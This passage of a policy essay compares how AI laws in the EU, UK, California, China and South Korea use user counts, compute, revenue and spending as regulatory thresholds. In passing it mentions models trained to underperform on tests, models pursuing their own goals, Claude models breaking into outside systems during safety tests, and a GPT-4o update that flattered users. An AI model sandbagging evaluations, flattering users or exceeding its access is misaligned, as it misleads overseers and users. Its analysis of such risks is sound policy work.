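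The extra duties are also poorly suited to risks that come from wide reach. Developers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. Röttger and colleagues studied the third draft and found that its four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, and that the drafters had intended this. The draft included discrimination and threats to democracy only among other risks for developers to consider.

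The final Code, published in July 2025, kept that emphasis. The four risks that every signatory must assess are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

Of the risks the Code names, manipulation is the closest to the concern about bias, but the Code describes it as a strategic attempt to distort what people believe, not an unplanned slant. The Code also states that a risk can grow with a model's reach. Developers must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide which ones qualify. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticizes the Act for leaving such decisions to the regulated companies.

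Röttger and colleagues consider the duties general enough to work anyway, since a developer could report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. That is possible, but some of the required work, such as protecting a model from theft, would not reduce its political bias. Testers who try to provoke the worst possible answer may also miss a mild slant across a thousand ordinary ones. To find it, they would have to ask many everyday questions about taxes or immigration and compare the answers.

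They also acknowledge that a criterion based on reach has drawbacks. It would apply to more companies, and it could draw attention away from the dangers that many people consider most serious. Officials would need to judge political and cultural bias as well as technical safety, and some governments would see that as political interference.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, also amended the AI Act to give user numbers a new role in deciding who supervises an AI system. It did not change the definition of systemic risk, Article 51 or Annex XIII, so the legal uncertainty about reach remains.

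Under the new Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. The preamble justifies this by citing the reach of these services and their potential to cause large and complex harm to society. A working paper from the Council of the EU notes that the Commission already supervises AI in these services under the Digital Services Act.

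If two online marketplaces each add a shopping assistant built on another company's model, both assistants face the same rules under the AI Act, but the marketplaces' user counts can affect who enforces them. The AI Office supervises the assistant if the marketplace has 50 million EU users and the Commission has designated it. A national authority normally supervises the assistant if the marketplace has 40 million.

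The change probably matters less for ChatGPT, the subject of Stanciuc's August 2026 report, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The amended Article 75 also puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does.

The arrangement addresses part of a gap that Carey identified. The AI Act places its systemic-risk duties on models, but people use systems, and a system can spread a model's faults without falling into a high-risk category. Putting the same officials in charge of both should help them trace a problem in a chatbot to its cause in the model, but the arrangement doesn't add any duties for the system.

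This arrangement may also work less smoothly than it sounds. The preamble makes the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act the starting point for judging AI in designated services, but it lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company whose assessment reveals a serious problem with its chatbot would have little reason to agree.

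Another amendment, the new Article 4a, lets developers of any AI model process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The article explicitly creates no obligation to check for bias, so a developer with a hundred million users can still choose not to check.

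### California's million users

California's AI Transparency Act covers makers of generative AI systems that are publicly available in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. The Act doesn't explicitly require the million to be Californians, so a system with most of its audience elsewhere can qualify. Lawmakers passed the Act in 2024 and later moved its start date to August 2, 2026.

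A company above the threshold must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered an image, video or sound recording. It must also put a hidden marker in content the system makes or alters and let users add a visible label. Its contracts with companies that license the system must require them to keep the marking function. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law does not cover text, so it does not address bad medical advice or chatbots that encourage delusions.

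Reach is a reasonable trigger for these duties because a marker is most useful when it appears on much of the content that people see, and a few popular systems probably make a large share of it. The harm from missing a small system depends on what people do with it. Based on total traffic, at least 149 of the 181 sexualized-image sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found had no more than a million monthly visitors, so they would fall outside the law. A label would also do little to help a teenager whose classmates already know that the picture is fake.

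A 2025 amendment adds a second user count. From January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must detect and show information about where content came from. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has no user threshold, so even the smallest operators must meet its duties, such as having a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

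### China's rules for humanlike chatbots

China's rules for the same kind of product include a user threshold. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments jointly issued the rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Typical examples are AI companions, virtual partners and AI counselors. The rules do not cover ordinary customer service bots or work assistants.

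The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the events that oblige a provider to assess its service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator:

- it launches a humanlike service or adds humanlike features;
- new technology greatly changes the service;
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may threaten national security or the public interest.

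The provider must assess safety at launch, before anyone has used the product, and again when the service reaches the user threshold. Latham & Watkins also describes assessments at both points. The launch assessment addresses the main weakness of using reach as a trigger, which is that it usually comes too late.

A threshold of 100,000 monthly users is about 0.007% of China's population, while the threshold in the EU's platform rule is 10% of the EU's population. China's threshold can be this low because the rules cover only products that can foster emotional dependence. An equally low threshold for every website would produce more reports than regulators could handle.

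People rarely delete their accounts, so a service's count of registered users mostly rises even when people stop using the service. A companion app with a million old accounts and 5,000 active users would still pass the threshold. More worryingly, an app with 99,000 users who talk to a virtual partner for hours every day can stay below it.

Some of the other rules address intensity of use directly. Providers of any size may not make fostering dependence a goal of their service or offer virtual intimate relationships to children. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, also called for providers to prompt users to pause after more than two hours of continuous use. It called for safety assessments to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Data on age and length of use would help a regulator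 judge the danger much more than the user count that prompted the report.

### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, uses user counts, among other criteria, to determine which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative. A company with no office in the country must appoint one if its service averaged at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year, if its total yearly revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), or if its AI services alone earned at least 10 billion won. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, for example by submitting safety documents. A company that fails to appoint one faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

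The Act's safety duties for the most powerful models depend on training compute rather than user counts, and its duties for "high-impact" systems depend on their use in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. The user count only helps to ensure that foreign companies have someone in Korea who responds to the regulator. It works well for this purpose because the more Koreans use a foreign service, the more often officials will need to contact its provider.

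One million daily users is a much higher bar than one million monthly users. If monthly users open a service on one day in five, on average, it needs about five million of them to reach one million daily users.

### What each count sets in motion

| Law | User count | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month | Risk assessment, mitigation, audit and other duties |
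| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered businesses | A presumption that helps the Commission to designate a model |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million a month | Detection tool and markers for images, video and audio |
| China's humanlike chatbot rules | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | Safety assessment and a report to the regulator |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million a day | A local representative |

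Only the Digital Services Act imposes a broad set of safety duties because of the user count itself. In California, China and Korea, a company that passes the threshold has to complete a limited task, which it can do without changing its product much. Crossing one of these thresholds by accident therefore does a company little harm, but the thresholds also do little to protect the public from a dangerous service that stays below them.

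Suppose a companion app has 300,000 monthly users in each of China, the EU, Korea and California, and many of them are lonely teenagers. In China, it would need a safety assessment because of its size. It would fall below the user thresholds in the EU and in Korea, where the threshold is a million daily users. In California, SB 243 would cover it because it is a companion app. The state's AI Transparency Act would apply only if the app also generated images, video or sound and had more than a million users worldwide.

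## Combining reach with capability, use and company size

California's companion chatbot law covers apps based on what they do, and the EU's platform rule covers services based on how many people use them. Lawmakers can also use a model's capability or its developer's size as criteria. Each criterion misses some dangerous systems, so several recent laws combine two or three.

### How the number of users compares with other measures

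Heim and Koessler rated 11 measures that a regulator could use to find risky general-purpose models. The table gives their ratings for the four that come up most often in debates about AI law. "Applications" means what people use a model for.

| Criterion | Number of users | Applications | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | High for some risks, low for others | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium to high |
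| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | High | Low to medium |
| Measurable before development | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Measurable before deployment | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Need for frequent updates | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

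The number of users is a good proxy for potential harm from accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but a poor one for harm from a model that pursues its own goals or is stolen before launch.

Heim and Koessler barely explain their other ratings for the number of users, but the reasons are easy to guess. Companies already count their accounts, and they can't cut their user numbers without losing business. Outsiders can estimate the traffic to a website but not to an API. User numbers also grow so fast that a threshold covering five services one year might cover 20 the next.

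Training compute is easier than reach to calculate in advance, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so about 1,000 of them would take a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model, so evading the threshold tends to reduce the danger too.

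Compute tracks risk only indirectly, because it is a rough guide to capability and capability is a rough guide to danger. Capability tests track risk more closely, but small changes in wording can change the results, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company can also choose favorable tests or train its model to underperform when tested.

Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as the first filter and capability tests as the second. They also suggest pairing compute with the number of users, so that regulators catch the most widely used models. They don't specify how to combine the two thresholds, but regulators can be sure of catching those models only if passing either threshold is enough.

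Suppose a country has 500 general-purpose models, of which 20 pass a compute threshold, 15 pass a user threshold and eight pass both. A rule that requires both would cover eight models, and a rule that accepts either would cover 27. Seven of the 19 additional models are widely used but fall below the compute threshold.

### Matching the threshold to the aim of the law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts thresholds into four kinds:

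| Kind | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US businesses with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain injury records |
| Cost-level | Training compute | US factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
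| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU's 45-million-user rule |

Its main advice is to choose the kind of threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislator who wants to spare startups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. One who wants to stop people from misusing a dangerous capability should test for that capability. A threshold based on impact suits a law about large-scale disruption or harm from wide adoption, and impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount.

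This is good advice, but many laws have several aims. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of models in its systemic-risk class to guard them against theft and reduce risks to society. No single threshold can fit both duties, because a developer should start guarding a model before anyone uses it, while some of the risks to society appear only once millions of people use it.

The timing of a measurement also limits which duties a law can attach to it. A law can't use a user count to decide who must check their training data, because the developer wouldn't learn that the duty applied until after training. Someone other than the company should also be able to check the measurement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a New York rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many showed no sign of complying.

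### Britain's size-and-function test

The UK's Online Safety Act combines the number of users with what a service lets them do. All regulated services must deal with illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must protect them. Services in three categories have extra duties. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026, gives the conditions:

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Function | Services listed |
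|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Recommends content | 11 in all, including YouTube, TikTok and X |
| 1 (alternative) | More than 7 million | Recommends content and lets users share other people's posts | Included in the 11 above |
| 2A | More than 7 million | General search engine | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search and an AI search tool in Facebook |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Private messages between users | 24, including Pornhub, Discord and Mumsnet |

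Category 1 services have the heaviest duties. They must protect journalism and political debate, enforce their own terms of service, and let adults filter out people who haven't verified their identity. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, many of the most significant duties won't apply until Ofcom has finished its codes of practice.

Ofcom based its Category 1 thresholds on a study of how posts spread. It concluded that the two most important features are software that recommends content and the ability to share other people's posts. Recommendations alone can spread a post widely on a service that reaches half the population, but Ofcom thought that a service reaching about 10%, the same share as in the EU's rule, would need both features.

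Ofcom also decided how far the law covers ChatGPT, a question the EU has left unsettled. The law's extra duties apply only to ChatGPT's search engine and the results it shows, so they don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching, which include many of the riskiest.

### Wikipedia's challenge

About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month, well above the 7-million threshold. Yet evidence in the High Court case *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) suggests it is much less dangerous than a social network. One study found that volunteers typically remove edits that break the rules within 61 seconds. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, received 664 takedown requests in 2024 and had to comply with four. In the same period, TikTok removed 63,723 items after reports of illegal content.

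The identity rule would also work badly on Wikipedia. Filtering out unverified users on a social network hides some posts, but on Wikipedia it could remove words from within a sentence. The first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II had 11 contributors, and removing some of their words would leave nonsense. The Wikimedia Foundation said it might have to cut its British audience by about three-quarters to avoid the rule.

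The foundation and a volunteer editor sued, arguing that the thresholds covered too much. The judge dismissed the case in August 2025 because a government may reasonably choose a broad rule that catches some harmless services and misses some harmful ones. But he accepted that such rules usually suit systems that make huge numbers of decisions, such as welfare or immigration. Category 1 would probably have fewer than 20 services, so Parliament could have let Ofcom judge each one.

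The usual argument for a simple user count is that individual decisions take too long, and the judge's concession weakens it. The argument is strong for a rule that could apply to thousands of services but much weaker for one that covers 11, particularly since Ofcom still took 17 months to publish its register after Parliament approved the thresholds.

The judge also warned that his decision did not give officials a "green light" to seriously impede Wikipedia. In July 2026, Ofcom left Wikipedia out of Category 1. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers, calls the basis for this decision "a novel reading of the law" in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*. Since Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, Ofcom must have decided that it lacks one of the two features. Adding that feature could therefore move Wikipedia into Category 1 even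 if its readership didn't grow.

### Small but dangerous sites

The British rules have the opposite problem, because they leave small sites that promote suicide or racist violence out of Category 1. In 2023, Baroness Morgan persuaded the House of Lords to change "and" to "or" in the bill, so that ministers could define Category 1 by function alone. In 2025, a new government still required a minimum number of users in both versions of the Category 1 test. The Lords voted 86 to 55 to express regret, according to the UK Parliament's record of the vote, but the rules took effect.

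In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), Lord Russell said that small groups of committed believers can do terrible harm by sharing material among themselves, so how widely it spreads is irrelevant. Lord Clement-Jones warned that harmful groups would move to sites with lighter rules.

Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that dropping the user number would bring in hundreds of small, harmless services. She also argued that the extra duties wouldn't help. Making a forum that exists to encourage suicide enforce its own terms would change nothing, because those terms don't forbid encouraging suicide, and tools for avoiding harmful posts wouldn't help people who went looking for such posts.

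Jones is largely right about those two duties, which suit a service whose owner wants to keep abuse out. She is less convincing about the public reports that categorized services must file, because regulators know least about small sites. Her claim about hundreds of harmless services depends on a rule based on common functions such as sharing. Ministers could have written a narrower rule, though they said they had looked for a workable one and found none.

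Ofcom can still act against small sites under the duties that apply to services of any size. In September 2026, it opened an enforcement program for adult sites and messaging services. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, Ofcom has contacted 25 services it considers high-risk. Several are adopting a system that recognizes known intimate images shared without consent, and several others have blocked British users. Ofcom plans to extend the program to smaller services.

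### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue, not on the number of users. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. New York's RAISE Act also reserves its main duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

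The compute and revenue criteria fit SB 53's aim of preventing catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. One capable attacker could cause that much harm, so a user count would be a poor way to choose which models to cover. The compute criterion selects models that might be capable enough to contribute to such harm, and the revenue criterion selects developers that can afford more compliance work.

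The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore meets the EU's threshold but isn't a frontier model in California, no matter how many people use it.

Both numbers will need revision as training methods change. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, recommend naming an institution with enough expertise to regularly update the definition of covered models. They consider compute an excellent first filter but would add capability tests, tiers and exemptions.

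### Regulating the developer

Some critics think any threshold based on models will go out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks. Its sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

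They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because much of its ability came from extra computing while it answered questions. They also object to thresholds based on dangerous abilities, because these would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

Regulating the company would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm carelessly, fail to notice a spy on its staff, or run a powerful model inside the company for months before release. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during safety tests had few or no users at the time, but a rule based on company spending would have covered Anthropic throughout.

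*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is wary of developer-level thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as number of employees, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't solve the case of DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company that built very influential models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far below their threshold, and they offer no very good answer.

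Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that splitting would be obvious. Defining research spending may be harder than preventing this. They criticize compute thresholds for leaving open whether failed training runs count, but a spending threshold would also require regulators to decide how much of a data center's cost is research when the same chips train models and serve customers.

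A spending rule is also a poor substitute for reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people could disrupt the economy even if the system couldn't help anyone build a weapon. A company could create such a system on a rented model and spend far less than $1 billion on research.

### Regulating by revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) also criticize compute and training cost as criteria. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in sparing them from regulation.

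Cost thresholds can be hard to apply because companies often build on one another's models. One example is a DeepSeek model based partly on Meta's Llama. Its final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it, including Meta's, probably cost close to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would cover the model or exempt it depending on whose spending counts.

One argument for using revenue to measure company size is that it comes from success in the market and pays for lawyers and audits. But a new company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a leading model and have no revenue for a year. Popular models that people can download for free may also earn their developers very little.

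The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice to use revenue as the measure. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably still separate small developers from large ones. That threshold would have exempted both Anthropic and OpenAI at their summer 2026 revenue.

Revenue is more useful for deciding how much work a company must do than for finding dangerous systems. SB 53 uses it this way, since the developer of a very large model has to publish a report even if its revenue is low.

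### Whether user counts arrive too late

Critics usually object that officials can measure reach only after release. The late 2024 Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that user counts are worse than compute at identifying capable models and may come too late to prevent harm. It also argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities, with no threshold, would ruin many startups.

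The objection that user counts are known too late is right about a new model that could help someone build a weapon in its first week. It is much weaker for companies that already have many users. In April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it already knew that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. A law could require any service above a set number of users to test major updates before release, because the count would already be known.

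A user count comes too late for a service's first launch. China deals with this by requiring a safety assessment when a humanlike chatbot launches and another when it reaches a set number of users. Companies can also release a product to a small share of users first.

Regulators can also watch services that are close to a threshold. Ofcom keeps a list of "emerging" services with at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1, and Wikipedia is on the list for this reason. A service growing by 10% a month would take about three months to go from 75% of the threshold to 100%, and one growing by 30% a month would take about one month. Being on the list brings no extra duties, so the early warning helps only if Ofcom uses the time to prepare.

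### Six systems and four triggers

The table applies one trigger of each kind to six systems from earlier sections:

- **Reach:** at least 45 million monthly direct users in the EU
- **Compute:** more than 10^25 operations to train the model
- **Use:** a list of sensitive purposes, which here includes driving, deciding on benefits and making sexual images of real people
- **Revenue:** more than $500 million a year for the company that makes or runs the system, including its parent

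| System | Reach | Compute | Use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market chatbot | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Robotaxi fleet | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if its parent is large |
| Benefits scorer | No | No | Yes | No, if an agency runs its own |
| Nudify site | No | No | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Unreleased frontier model | No | Yes | No | Yes, if a large company makes it |
| Shared API model | Only if its customers' users count | Usually | No, but some products built on it | Usually |

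The reach trigger clearly catches only the chatbot. The compute and use triggers together usually catch all six systems, but reach is still useful for a popular chatbot that runs on a smaller model, as the free version of Google's Gemini app does. The compute trigger might miss that chatbot, and the use trigger would miss it unless "companionship" or "medical advice" were on the list.

A threshold that covers a system also helps only if the resulting duties address that system's dangers. The EU's compute threshold triggers duties that mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A chatbot developer could fulfil those duties well and still release a model that encourages users' delusions. The duties for very large online platforms and search engines cover health and the protection of children, so they suit chatbots better, at least if they apply to ordinary chat.

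The table does not show false alarms, because all six systems in it deserve some attention. The reach trigger would flag a spelling checker with 60 million users, and the revenue trigger would flag a supermarket chain that uses AI to order fruit. The use trigger would treat a robotaxi company with few crashes the same as one with many, although a regulator could then compare their harm rates. The compute trigger probably has few false alarms among today's largest models, but it will have more as large training runs become routine.

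None of the triggers works well for a model that many companies use through an API. Compute and revenue thresholds usually cover its developer, but they don't show whether the model writes product descriptions for shops or schedules operations at hospitals, and neither would the customers' total number of users.
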